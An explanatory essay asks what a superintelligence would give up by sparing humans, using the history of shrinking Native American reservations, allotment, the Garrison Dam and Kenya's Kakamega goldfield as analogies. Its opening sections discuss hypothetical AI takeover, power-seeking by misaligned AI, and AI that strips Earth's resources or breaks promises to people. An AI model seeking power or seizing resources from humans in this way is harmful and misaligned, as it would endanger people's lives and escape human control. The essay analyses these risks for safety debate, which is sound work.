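# The cost of sparing humans: shrinking reservations and an expanding AI economy

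## What it costs to leave land to others

The cost of sparing humans is what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system would give up by leaving humanity the land, sunlight and tolerable climate that people need to live. Some writers think this cost is so small that such a system would accept it as a matter of course. Others point to the Native American reservations of the United States, many of which lay on land that settlers did not want and shrank once settlers wanted it. The dispute draws on physics and the history of colonization, but it is mainly about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource.

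Opportunity cost is what an owner gives up by not putting a resource to its most valuable other use. Suppose a farmer owns a field three days by wagon from the nearest market. Carting grain to town would cost as much as the grain could earn, so the farmer leaves the field alone, and a few families graze goats on it. Letting them stay costs the farmer nothing. Then a railway is built past the field. Grain grown there would now bring in, say, $300 a year after expenses, so each additional year the families stay costs the farmer $300. The cost has risen because the field could now be farmed at a profit, even though the soil and the families' use of it haven't changed.

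The size of that cost depends on whether it is counted in dollars or as a share of what the farmer has. If the railway also opens up a thousand other fields, $300 is a small share, though no longer nothing. If the goats are standing where the station should go, the cost of leaving them there may be most of what the farmer could gain from the railway. Even when $300 is a small share of what the farmer has, the farmer may still want it.

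A reservation is an area that the US government recognizes as the land of a Native American tribe. The government recognizes more than 570 tribal nations, and the reservations together cover an area about the size of Idaho. Tribes govern much of their own life there, but Congress and the federal courts hold greater power, both on the reservations and in the surrounding country. A reservation is therefore an enclave, an area that a stronger group leaves to a weaker one inside territory the stronger group controls. Treaties or statutes usually protect an enclave's borders, but how long the borders last depends partly on what the stronger group would gain by moving them.

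### Superintelligence, takeover and three attitudes to humans

*The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. No such system exists yet. A misaligned superintelligence would have goals its makers did not intend, where "goals" means only the outcomes that its choices steer towards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the idea that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same point in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has nothing like passion, but it contests every pawn because its search for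 winning positions leads it to do so.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the usual argument that such a system would seek power. Power and resources help with a very wide range of goals, so an AI with almost any goal has an incentive to gather them. Nobody has observed a superintelligence acting on this incentive. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify great confidence either that power-seeking by misaligned AI is a major threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat at all.

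An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, narrows the term slightly by excluding cases where AIs acquire their power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals, and cases where digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable share of the power. The definition doesn't require anyone to die. The cost of sparing humans might determine what happens to people if a takeover occurs, but it has little bearing on whether one will.

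How much the cost of leaving land to humans matters depends heavily on which of three attitudes the AI has. A hostile AI would set out to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounted to much the same thing, however little it would cost to spare them. Greenblatt thinks hostility is unlikely but not negligible, because humans feature heavily in AI training data and a system might come out of training with some specific and unpleasant preference about them. In notes he calls low-effort and very speculative, he guesses that hostility adds about a 4% chance of human extinction, given an AI takeover.

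An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, devotes *But why would the AI kill us?* to this case, and borrows a line of Yudkowsky's for it: the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but it has other uses for your atoms. People might die of such an AI's construction work without ever having figured in its plans. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the parallel is with chimpanzees. Both species are endangered, and malice has almost nothing to do with it. People want land and timber, and the chimpanzees live where the land and timber are. (It is not a pure case of indifference, since plenty of people do care about chimpanzees and work to protect them. The forest goes anyway.)

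Slight caring is a real preference for human survival that is very weak compared with the AI's other goals. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply after the car arrived and which remain because some people like having them around. An AI that cares slightly about people need not leave them their land. Greenblatt observes that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house the survivors in a shelter. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them. So "sparing humans" covers several outcomes, from an Earth left much as it is to a sealed habitat, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

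### The reassuring argument and the reply to it

The reassuring argument is popular among "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They usually offer it as a single remark, that space is big. Written out, it has more parts:

1. The solar system holds vastly more matter and energy than the Earth does.
2. Humans need only a very small part of it.
3. So leaving humans what they need would cost a superintelligence almost nothing.
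4. A superintelligence would accept a cost of almost nothing.
5. So it would spare humans.

The first two steps are sound, and some of the best numbers supporting them come from Yudkowsky, who rejects the conclusion. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, or one part in 2.2 billion. Suppose an AI built a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that together catch much or all of its light. Leaving a gap to keep the Earth lit would reduce the energy it collects by about that fraction. A person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This understates what humans need, because growing their food takes much more light than ends up as energy in their bodies, but even all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is only one part in 2.2 billion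 of the Sun's output.

Greenblatt reaches a similar answer with a different argument. He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI, which would have to expand its industry a little more slowly to avoid killing them. He expects the delay to be probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would lose the AI well under a billionth of cosmic resources (all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach). Step 3 therefore has support from people who disagree about nearly everything that follows it.

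Step 4 is the weak point in the argument. Most people would readily give up a billionth of what they own to save a life, which makes the step sound like common sense, but they would do so because they care about the life. An AI that doesn't care has no reason to accept even a small loss. Yudkowsky makes this point by remarking that Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, will not hand a stranger $77. The abundance of other resources doesn't help, since an AI can take both the Earth and the asteroids, as Soares's indifferent AI does. Getting from step 3 to step 5 requires a further premise, which the size of the solar system cannot supply, that somebody with power over the outcome has a reason to accept the loss.

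*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* proposes that human and AI economies would drift apart until they ran in parallel with very little contact, so that to later generations it might seem as if superintelligence had never happened. No one would have to give up resources to spare humans, because the two sides would stop wanting the same things. But this doesn't hold for land, energy and sunlight, which are useful for almost any large project. The incentive to gather them is what makes a takeover plausible in the first place.

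The comparison with reservations raises a separate difficulty, because steps 1 to 3 do not specify a time. Settlers also gave up little by leaving reservations alone while they had no use for the land. Once they found a use for it, they had to give up more to leave it alone, as with the farmer's field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the corresponding worry about AI. Most goals require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, and a superintelligence that kept building would eventually divert resources from human use, perhaps by covering the planet's surface with datacentres or capturing all the light of the Sun.

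This reply establishes less than it may seem to, insofar as it infers a large cost from a rising one. The reservations were a noticeable part of the continent that settlers were filling, but the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so the cost of sparing it could rise a long way from zero and still be tiny. However, an AI economy would start on the Earth. In its first years, the planet's surface would be nearly all it had to work with, and it would still have to build its way towards the rest of the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about an AI that would be content with a few solar systems, arguing that the most direct way to get them begins with extracting the Earth's resources. Whether the cost of sparing humans looks tiny or substantial depends a good deal on whether one compares it with what the AI will eventually have or with what it has at the time.

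Several people have compared AI with colonization. Scott Alexander suggested in 2023, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that humans might end up like Native Americans in the modern United States, beaten and poor but surviving under the same laws as everyone else, and he asked why tribes have kept any land. Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that no law of economics guaranteed Europeans more profit from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. A 2026 survey of historical analogies on the web forum LessWrong added the British settlement of Australia.

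An analogy of this kind can suggest a mechanism, such as a border that fails when the land behind it gains value, but it cannot give the probability that the mechanism will operate in a new case. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected precedents to get starting probabilities for an AI catastrophe, but he conceded that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Alexander's own scenario illustrates the risk of inferring odds from history. Native Americans survived as landholding nations, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster Alexander consulted, gave humans only about a 5% chance of a similar outcome.

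### How large, who pays, and for how long

A good part of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions: how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, who would bear that loss, and whether it would stay small. An exchange in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* shows how easily the first two get confused. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for numbers and estimated that an AI might gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh that gain, so the discussion should be about whether an AI would have one. Soares replied more than once that he had been writing about an AI with no such preference. He does doubt that an AI would care about humans, but his post did not set out to argue it. Neither man refuted the other, because an AI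 with no preference about human survival would still have a reason to take a gain as small as the one Christiano estimated.

An AI might also bear the cost of sparing humans for reasons other than caring about them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple economic model in which a purely acquisitive superintelligence stops short of taking everything, under conditions he calls surprisingly weak. If humans can flee from one AI to a rival, the AIs have to compete for them. If a single AI controls all humans, it has a stake in what they produce. Greenblatt also allows that other powerful beings might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. These proposals all concern who would bear the cost, and each could fail even if the cost were only a trillionth of the AI's resources.

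The cost of leaving land to others can change over time, so an estimate of it needs a date. Reservations are a well-documented case of this cost rising, with records of which land was lost and how. In an automated economy, how long the cost stays small depends on how fast machines could build more machines and how much extra heat the Earth can shed while staying cool enough for people. Those limits make it possible to estimate the cost as a share of what an AI has at the time and of what it could ever reach. The size of the cost should be estimated before asking who would bear it. That could be humans with something to sell, an AI with a weak preference for keeping them, or perhaps no one, if AIs were racing each other and none could slow down without falling behind.

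## How reservations lost land once settlers wanted it

Even when its land becomes more valuable, a reservation shrinks only if someone presses for the land and someone with authority finds a legal way to hand it over. The best-documented reservations followed roughly the same sequence. A government set land aside when outsiders saw little use for it. Gold, a railway, demand for farms or a plan for a dam later made it valuable to them. People who stood to profit lobbied for the land or simply moved in, and the government that had promised to keep them out transferred title through an agreement, a statute or a compulsory purchase. Statistical studies have tested whether tribes generally lost the land that settlers valued most, but the histories of individual reservations are better evidence of who acted at each step and what they gained.

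### The Great Sioux Reservation

In the Treaty of Fort Laramie of 1868, the United States set aside about 25 million acres for the Sioux, including all of what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River. (The acreage comes from the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Rosebud Sioux Tribe v. Kneip*, reproduced on FindLaw.) The government promised that no unauthorized person would ever settle there. It also agreed that any later treaty giving up part of the land would be valid only if three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed it.

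Farmers had little reason to object. *The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation* (Neville and Anderson 2013) quotes a description of western South Dakota as dry country with poor soils, where even subsistence gardens failed in many years. The government also signed the treaty to end its war with the Sioux, whose leaders Red Cloud and Crazy Horse had been raiding successfully along the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. In 1868 the land was worth little to outsiders and would have been expensive to take, but both of these things changed within ten years.

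In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer found gold in the Black Hills, on the reservation's western side. The Supreme Court recounted what followed in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). At first the army kept prospectors out on General Sheridan's orders, sometimes by force, although Sheridan made it known that he would support settlement if Congress extinguished the treaty rights. In 1875 a government commission offered the Sioux $6 million for the Hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. The talks failed because the Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and would not sell for less than $70 million. By November President Grant had confidentially decided that the army would stop resisting the miners, who were digging in the Hills before anyone had bought them.

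The government took another fifteen months to get legal title to the Black Hills. That winter it ordered Sioux who were hunting outside the reservation, as the treaty allowed, to come in by the end of January or be treated as hostile. The weather made it impossible to meet the deadline. Custer died at the Little Bighorn in the war that followed, but the Sioux who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and came to depend on government rations. Their treaty right to rations had run out in 1872, and in August 1876 Congress voted to stop the food unless they gave up the Black Hills. A new commission brought a finished agreement, which about 10% of the adult men signed. Congress enacted it anyway in February 1877, taking some 7.5 million acres from the reservation. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5% interest a year. The Sioux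 have refused to accept the award, which Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts at more than $2 billion.

Miners and Congress wanted the Black Hills for their gold, but that doesn't explain why the Sioux, who had turned down $6 million in 1875, got only a conditional promise of rations two years later. By then the government had disarmed many of them and controlled their food. The land had become both more valuable and easier to take, and it is hard to tell from this one case which change mattered more.

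*A History of the Sioux Agreement*, T. A. Bland's 1888 pamphlet against the scheme, traced the pressure to open the middle of the reservation to the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railroad, which had a charter for a line from the Missouri to the Black Hills. A railway could earn far more with farms and towns along it than it could crossing empty country. In 1882 a government commission asked the Sioux for about 11 million acres and offered cattle worth at most 9 cents an acre. It told the chiefs that they were only dividing the land among the Sioux tribes. Bland was a partisan, but a Senate subcommittee went to investigate and agreed with him that the commissioners had used threats and falsehoods and had collected only 430 signatures from a population of 28,000. The Senate dropped the agreement. Henry Dawes of Massachusetts, a member of the subcommittee, then introduced a bill to take the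 same land on better terms.

Congress eventually passed a law of this kind in March 1889, and President Harrison reported that a commission of Charles Foster, William Warner and General George Crook sought the Sioux's consent to it. This time three-fourths of the men agreed. U.S. Congress' *An act to divide a portion of the reservation of the Sioux* required settlers to pay $1.25 an acre in the first three years, 75 cents in the next two and 50 cents after that. It also gave the Sioux a $3 million fund, but the government would recover that amount from land sales before they received any more of the proceeds. The consent rule had held for seven years and raised the price considerably, but the Sioux still lost about half of their remaining land.

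The other half became six separate reservations. Settlers got farms, and the railways got rights of way, with up to twenty acres for stations in every ten miles of track. The towns of Chamberlain and Pierre each got an island in the Missouri as a public park. The acreages do not add up exactly. Taking 7.5 million acres from 25 million leaves 17.5 million, but Bland's figure of 11 million for half the reservation implies a total of about 22 million. The figures differ partly because the 1889 reservation ran north to the Cannonball River, beyond the 1868 boundary. The rest of the difference is probably due to rough surveying.

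One of the six was Rosebud, with 3.2 million acres. In 1901 three-fourths of its men agreed to sell the unallotted land in Gregory County for $1.04 million, but Congress would not put up the money. It preferred to pass on settlers' payments as they came in. Early in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, a case about Kiowa land, that Congress could override treaties with tribes. When the government's negotiator, James McLaughlin, took the new terms to Rosebud that summer, only a majority of the men agreed. Congress opened Gregory County in 1904 without the consent of three-fourths of them, and opened land in Tripp and Lyman counties (1907) and Mellette County (1910) the same way. The tribe eventually received payment for nearly all of this land. Of the five counties that Rosebud had covered wholly or in part, only Todd County remained.

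After *Lone Wolf*, a tribe that refused to sell risked getting a worse deal. According to North Dakota Studies, McLaughlin told the council at Standing Rock, another of the six reservations, that Congress might take more land if they did not agree to an opening. They gave up 668,160 acres, about half of what Congress had wanted. The consent rule of 1868 gave tribes some protection while the government treated it as binding, but only American courts could enforce it, and they declined to. Any promise of land that a misaligned superintelligence made to people would have the same weakness, because no court could enforce it against the AI.

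### Allotment as protection and as a way to lose land

The Sioux law of 1889 also provided for dividing the new reservations into family plots. Congress had adopted this policy, called allotment, for reservations in general in the Dawes Act of 1887, named after the same Senator Dawes. Many supporters sincerely thought allotment would help the tribes. They believed that owning property made people industrious, and that tribes holding land in common would never become self-supporting. Neville and Anderson report that reformers including Dawes also knew how badly settlers wanted reservation land, and that some hoped individual ownership would protect it from them.

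Reformers who supported opening reservations to settlers had some reason to think that tribal land would not last anyway. At a congressional hearing on the Sioux bill in 1886, which Bland attended as an opponent, Bishop Hare of the Episcopal Church warned that the people of Dakota would not much longer "peaceably allow" the reservation to block the territory's progress. Hare disliked parts of the bill but was willing to accept it, and Herbert Welsh of the Indian Rights Association, a reform group, took the same side. The same people often argued, in the same speech, for protecting the tribes and for opening their land.

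Senator Henry Teller of Colorado thought allotment would be a disaster, and Bland's National Indian Defense Association held that Native Americans should be free to choose whether to allot their land. Even Bland thought the Sioux could spare some land if the government paid fairly, but he objected to the low price and the compulsion.

*Dawes General Allotment Act*, an entry in the *Dictionary of American History*, lists the basic terms. Each head of a household received 160 acres, each single adult and each orphan 80, and each other child 40. The Sioux law doubled the plot for heads of families to 320 acres. The government held title to the plots in trust for 25 years, during which nobody could tax or sell them. After that the owner was to receive a fee patent, meaning the same full title as any other American landowner. Land left over once everyone had a plot counted as surplus, and the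 government bought it and sold it to settlers.

Suppose a reservation has 500,000 acres and 1,000 families with two children each. The parents' plots take up 160,000 acres and the children's 80,000, which leaves a surplus of 260,000 acres, more than half the reservation. The surplus depended on a fixed allowance per person and the number of people alive at the time, not on how much land the tribe hunted over or would need for its grandchildren. A tribe that disease or war had reduced would have a larger surplus, because fewer people were left to claim plots.

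The plots themselves were supposed to be safe for 25 years. In 1906 Congress passed the Burke Act, which let the government issue a fee patent early to anyone it judged competent to manage their own affairs. Charles Burke, the South Dakota congressman who sponsored it, also sponsored the bills to open Rosebud. Early patents no doubt benefited some owners, but once an owner held full title, the local authorities could tax the plot, a bank could lend against it and a neighbour could buy it.

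Native Americans then lost land in several ordinary ways. Many owners sold. The Office of Indian Affairs acknowledged that most of those it declared competent wanted to sell immediately, understandably, since many plots were too small to farm commercially. Others had never paid property tax before and lost their land when they failed to pay it. Owners who had mortgaged a plot could lose it to the lender. Allottees at first could not leave their land by will, so many plots that stayed in trust passed in shares to all the owner's heirs. From early in the twentieth century, the government could also sell these inherited plots.

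Fraud played a part in some of these losses, but tribes could lose land without it. A family with a dry quarter-section it couldn't farm might have been better off selling it, and might have received a fair price. The tribe still lost the land for good, and other people's farms came to separate the remaining plots. An enclave can shrink this way without anyone breaking a promise if its people are poor and their land can be taxed and sold.

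### From 138 million acres to about 50 million

Summaries of the allotment period usually put Indian land at 138 million acres in 1887, but they differ on how much was left in 1934. Some give 48 million acres, as in *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*, a training page from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Others give 52 million, as in the *Dictionary of American History*. The total loss is therefore either 90 million or 86 million acres, depending on which 1934 figure is used. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss at "more than 86 million acres", or over 60% of the land that tribes still had in 1887.

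The 52 million figure comes from Wilson's *Indian Land Problems*, an official land-planning report that counted 52,142,935 acres in 1934, made up of 34.3 million acres of tribal land, 17.6 million of allotments and 0.2 million set aside for agencies, schools and the like. The origin of the 48 million figure is less clear. In 1934 *Time* printed 47 million in an article on John Collier, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, who was then campaigning for the law that ended allotment. A yearly table in Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* lists 47.4 million acres of tribal land for 1933, out of a total of 52.7 million. The lower figure therefore probably comes from a count made around the time of Collier's campaign, which left out some of the land Wilson included, so 52 million is the safer number.

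The yearly table needs careful reading because its total leaves out allotments for most of the 1920s, which is why it falls as low as 30 million acres in 1928. The well-known figure of 138 million acres matches the table's entries for 1884 and 1885 better than its entry for 1887, which is 136.4 million.

None of these totals separates surplus land from lost allotments, but the two counts of allotments in trust give a rough split. Butler and Gutmann count 37.2 million acres by 1920, and Wilson counts 17.6 million by 1934. At least 19.5 million acres of allotments were therefore lost, or more if owners had already sold a good deal before 1920. That leaves at most about 66 million of the 86 million acres as surplus land, which the government bought or opened to settlers without ever allotting it. This is consistent with FEMA's view that most of the loss was surplus land. Lost allotments could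 make up the larger part only if another 23 million acres of them had gone by 1920, which seems unlikely when the amount in trust was still growing. The split is approximate because the government also added land to some reservations during these years, which offset part of the loss.

"Surplus" is also an imprecise term for most of the lost land. Wilson's *Indian Land Tenure, Economic Status, and Population Trends* lists land that tribes had ceded separately from surplus land opened to settlement. The Sioux gave up their 11 million acres in 1889, before the new reservations were allotted, and Butler and Gutmann's total falls by 12 million acres between 1889 and 1890. Much of the loss attributed to the Dawes Act therefore came from the older practice of negotiating large cessions under pressure, which allotment made easier to justify.

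### A dam and a goldfield

Governments also took protected land without claiming that this would benefit its owners. The Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota, home of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, lay along the Missouri where federal engineers wanted to build the Garrison Dam for flood control and electricity. The government used its power to acquire land for public works, with compensation. The project required 152,360 acres, more than a quarter of the reservation, according to Prairie Public's *Bottomlands Relocation* (2021). The Army Corps of Engineers began work in April 1946, while the tribes were still bargaining over the land that the dam would flood. The government did not acquire that land until 1949, according to *Indian Issues* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

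The electricity and flood protection from the Missouri dams went mostly to people elsewhere. The engineers changed their plans to protect the town of Williston, but not to protect the tribes. Fort Berthold lost the most, but the dams flooded more than 350,000 acres on seven reservations, according to later GAO testimony. The river bottoms had been the tribes' best land, with timber and wildlife as well as soil, and their value was disputed. ICT, a Native American news outlet, reports that GAO estimated further compensation at up to $149 million, while a committee under Donald Hodel, then Secretary of the Interior, arrived at $411.8 million. The tribes received about $140 million. In 2016 the government returned nearly 25,000 acres, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Interior Department and Army Corps Announce Restoration of Tribal Lands* (2016).

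In Kenya, then a British colony, the protection was new and its drafters had foreseen the danger. A bill in the Kenya Gazette (1928) set aside reserves for the "native tribes of the Colony for ever", and the governor told the colony's legislature that the aim was to put the land "beyond the range of political pressure or interest". The bill became law in May 1930. It allowed the government to remove land from a reserve for mining, but the Colonial Office in London had insisted that the governor add land of equal area, and as far as possible equal value, in exchange.

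Prospectors then found gold at Kakamega, in the densely settled North Kavirondo reserve. In December 1932, two years and seven months after the law took effect, the colony amended it. The government could now pay money instead of providing other land when it took land temporarily for a mining lease. It also no longer had to consult the local native council. Lord Lugard, a former colonial governor, attacked the change in a House of Lords speech printed in Hansard's *Native Rights in Kenya*. He pointed out that a "temporary" lease might run for 42 years or more, and that people who could not in practice buy land outside the reserve had limited use for money. The colony's chief native commissioner had reportedly said that consulting the reserve's residents would be a farce, since they were unlikely to agree whatever the compensation.

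Lugard also explained that the government wanted the change because the colony had a huge budget deficit and many European settlers were close to bankruptcy after locusts, drought and falling prices. The colonial secretary, Philip Cunliffe-Lister, defended the amendment in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1932). He said that the gold belonged to the Crown and that he would be failing in his duty if he held up its development "on a technical point". He expected Africans to benefit more than anyone, from compensation, wages and a market for their crops, and he promised them other land wherever it was available. His argument had some merit, and some Africans did welcome the miners at first, but he was treating the guarantee of land for land as a technicality in the first serious case to which it applied.

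Kakamega is a milder case than the Black Hills, because the leased land was supposed to go back to the reserve and the law continued to protect the rest. But Hansard (1933) records that in May 1933 a member of Parliament presented a petition from 17 Africans in the reserve. They complained that their own authorities had not consented when the government changed a law meant to secure their land for ever, and that money could not fully make up for the land they lost.

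## Which land was taken and which was left

If settlers took reservation land for what they could earn from it, reservations with good soil, rain and railways should have lost land sooner than those without, and the land tribes kept should be poorer than the land they lost. The Black Hills and the Missouri bottoms fit this pattern, but historians may have written about those places partly because the land was valuable. A fair test also has to include reservations that were never opened to settlers, and several economists and sociologists have tried to do this.

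### Better farmland went sooner

Leonard Carlson, an economic historian, found that allotment came earlier in states with faster population growth and more rainfall, according to a summary of his work in Leonard, Parker and Anderson (2017), a preliminary draft. He concluded that outside economic interests determined the course of allotment. In his view, Congress had left the policy open-ended, and people who wanted land bent it to their purposes. Native Land Information System's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* includes a passage in which he rejects the idea that the policy was "a thinly veiled scheme to expropriate Indian land". But a state can contain both good farmland and near-desert, so comparing states can't show whether officials targeted the better reservations.

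The 2017 draft tests that directly, using a digitized 1885 map of reservations to work out how much of each was prime farmland. Land counted as prime if it got at least 15 inches of rain between March and August and its soil scored at least 13 on an index from 0 to 20. The index depends on soil structure and ignores fertilizer and moisture, so a century of good or bad farming should not have changed the scores much. The draft then compares 142 reservations, allowing for railways, nearby population growth, minerals, distance from the nearest fort and several other differences.

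A reservation made up entirely of prime land was about 21 percentage points more likely to undergo allotment than one with none, and allotment came about 26 years sooner. The timing result is statistically much stronger than the result for whether allotment happened at all. Both results compare extremes, and only 24% of the land on the average reservation was prime. If the effect is proportional, allotment would have come six or seven years earlier on the average reservation than on one with no prime land. Nearby railways and valuable gold and silver mines also led to earlier allotment. *Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* (Leonard, Parker and Anderson, 2020), the published version, keeps the main finding that the government promoted private title and outside settlement where the land was good.

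This pattern fits both opportunity cost and the reformers' stated aims. As the draft acknowledges, someone who sincerely wanted Native Americans to become farmers would have started with the reservations where farming could succeed. Carlson's figures on farming are some evidence against the reformers' sincerity. Before allotment, the acreage that Native Americans cultivated per person was growing by more than 10% a year on 18 of the 33 reservations he studied, and after allotment they fell further behind white farmers. But the policy may have been meant to promote farming and failed.

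Settlers' behaviour is better evidence than the timing of the policy. Among reservations that went through allotment, those with less prime land have more tribally owned land today. Leonard and colleagues suggest that the government declared poor land surplus too, but the tribe kept it because settlers never claimed it. If they are right, the reformers' motives don't matter here, because settlers could have taken the land and chose not to.

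A study of individual plots finds a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, compared 26,393 plots of 160 acres whose owners had received full title with 42,164 that were still in trust. Soil quality averaged 11.6 on the plots with full title and 9.7 on those in trust. Within a single township, a square six miles on each side, the gap was only 0.4, and within a square of two miles it all but disappeared. So the better districts lost their protection more often, but there is no sign that officials picked out the better plots within a district. (Soil doesn't vary much over two miles, so they had little to pick from.)

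Some owners with full title kept their land, so the study measures the loss of protection, not of land. It also leaves out surplus land, which Native Land Information System puts at about 60 million acres. Chance played a large part in which plots stayed protected. Many were still in their 25-year trust period in 1934, when the government stopped issuing full titles in this way. People born later received their plots later and were less likely to have full title by then, so a family might still have its land today because a grandparent was born in 1905 rather than 1885.

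Between 1970 and 2010, incomes were lowest on reservations where about 44% of the land had been prime in 1885. Reservations with little prime land, which had attracted the least interest, earned roughly 16% more. Leonard and colleagues attribute this to allotment ending before it was complete. Middling land was often good enough for the government to divide up, but it did so too late for the owners to get full title before allotment ended in 1934. Their heirs have since shared the plots in ever smaller fractions. Poor land mostly stayed undivided, under the tribe's control.

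### What tribes held before and after

Farrell, Burow and colleagues made a wider comparison in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (*Science*, 2021), matching the earliest documented lands of tribes in the contiguous United States with the lands the same tribes hold now. The total area fell by 93.9%. About 42% of the tribes have no recognized land, and the others hold on average 2.6% of what they once had. These percentages probably overstate the shrinkage, because the study counts a whole county as historical land if a tribe was present in any part of it, but measures today's land by exact boundaries. Some tribes' earlier lands are missing from the historical record, which has the opposite effect. Neither problem is large enough to change the overall picture.

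Present-day tribal lands are worse than historical ones in some ways and better in others. They get 23% less rain, have nearly two more days a year above 100°F, and are 19% less likely to lie over the kind of rock basin that holds oil and gas. These differences fit the view that tribes ended up with land settlers didn't want, but the present lands are also lower and flatter, which generally makes farming easier, and their soils hold about as much carbon. Farrell and colleagues' explanation is that the historical territories included a great deal of mountain country that the federal government now owns. Tribes lost this high ground, which hardly any settlers wanted to plough, as well as valleys that many settlers wanted.

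The oil result needs care because officials who drew boundaries before 1859, when the first commercial well in the United States was drilled, could not have been avoiding oil. In the 1830s the government moved the Cherokee, Creek and other tribes to land in Oklahoma that turned out to hold a disproportionate share of the country's oil and gas. Those tribes later went through allotment in full, and according to Dippel and colleagues all 119,000 of their allotments passed into full title. Neither study shows that oil was the reason. The case does show that the original choice of land can do little to protect an enclave, because the people who choose it may be wrong about what it will be worth.

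Farrell and colleagues compare tribes' land at two dates, so they can't distinguish land that was poor when the government assigned it from land that was poor because tribes had lost the good parts by the second date. Their study is the best evidence of how much tribes lost, but the work on allotment is more useful for explaining why.

### The falling price of taking land

Settlers, or the government acting for them, had to weigh what they would gain from the land against the difficulty and risk of taking it. Allen and Leonard (2021), in *Late Homesteading*, argue that this difficulty and risk fell sharply late in the nineteenth century. Until about 1870 the government signed treaties because it wanted safe routes to the coast and lacked the power to seize everything else. By 1890 it could confiscate tribal land without much fear of violence or of opposition in Congress. It could still lose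 in court, however, because it had obtained some of the land through coercion or by changing treaties unilaterally.

Allen and Leonard think homesteading was partly a way of dealing with that risk. Under the homestead laws, settlers got land nearly free if they lived on it for five years. Allen and Leonard count 69% of all homesteads as dating from 1895 to 1930, after the frontier had supposedly closed, and find that these late homesteads were concentrated on land the government had taken in legally doubtful ways. This pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone planned it, because the land taken late was also the land still available late, so homesteaders would have gone there anyway. Whether or not it was planned, once farms and towns covered such land, a tribe that won its case could realistically expect money but not the land itself, as the Sioux found in 1980.

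Land became more valuable in the same decades as tribes became less able to defend it. The study of 142 reservations controls for distance from forts, but no study has a good measure of how hard each tribe would have been to dispossess. The comparison between reservations therefore supports opportunity cost as an explanation of the order in which land was taken. The weakness of the tribes may matter as much as opportunity cost in explaining why so much was taken.

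### Why large losses stopped in 1934

A purely economic account has more trouble explaining why tribes lost land much more slowly after 1934. From 1887 to 1934 they lost an average of about 1.8 million acres a year. Congress then passed the Indian Reorganization Act, which ended allotment and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely. Dippel and colleagues note that under the old policy the government would eventually have divided every reservation and given every plot full title. Land values have risen enormously since then, but losses on the old scale have not returned. In the worst later period, between 1948 and 1957, the government was encouraging Native Americans to move to cities and removed protection from more than 2.5 million acres. The annual rate was about a seventh of the earlier one.

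Trust land has grown slightly since 1934, probably by around 4 million acres. UCLA Anderson Review gives the present total as about 56 million acres, while Native Land Information System gives 66 million. The lower figure fits the other numbers better. The National Congress of American Indians says that tribes have regained about 8% of the 90 million acres lost, or some 7 million. Adding that to the 52 million acres of 1934 and subtracting the losses of the 1950s leaves between 56 and 57 million.

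Congress ended allotment in 1934 after Commissioner Collier had campaigned for the change and the Meriam Report, a critical official study from 1928, had documented the damage. Some economists add that the Bureau of Indian Affairs would have had nothing left to manage once all the land was in private hands. The Depression also mattered. Crop prices had collapsed, drought was ruining farms on the Plains, and few people were eager for another dry quarter-section, so settlers lost less from the end of allotment than they would have in 1910.

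Although the United States was willing to stop taking land it had little immediate use for, it would not pay much to return land that other people were already using. In 1935 the National Resources Board, a federal planning body, recommended spending $103 million to acquire 25 million acres for tribes, or about $4 an acre. White ranchers objected, and Congress approved $5 million.

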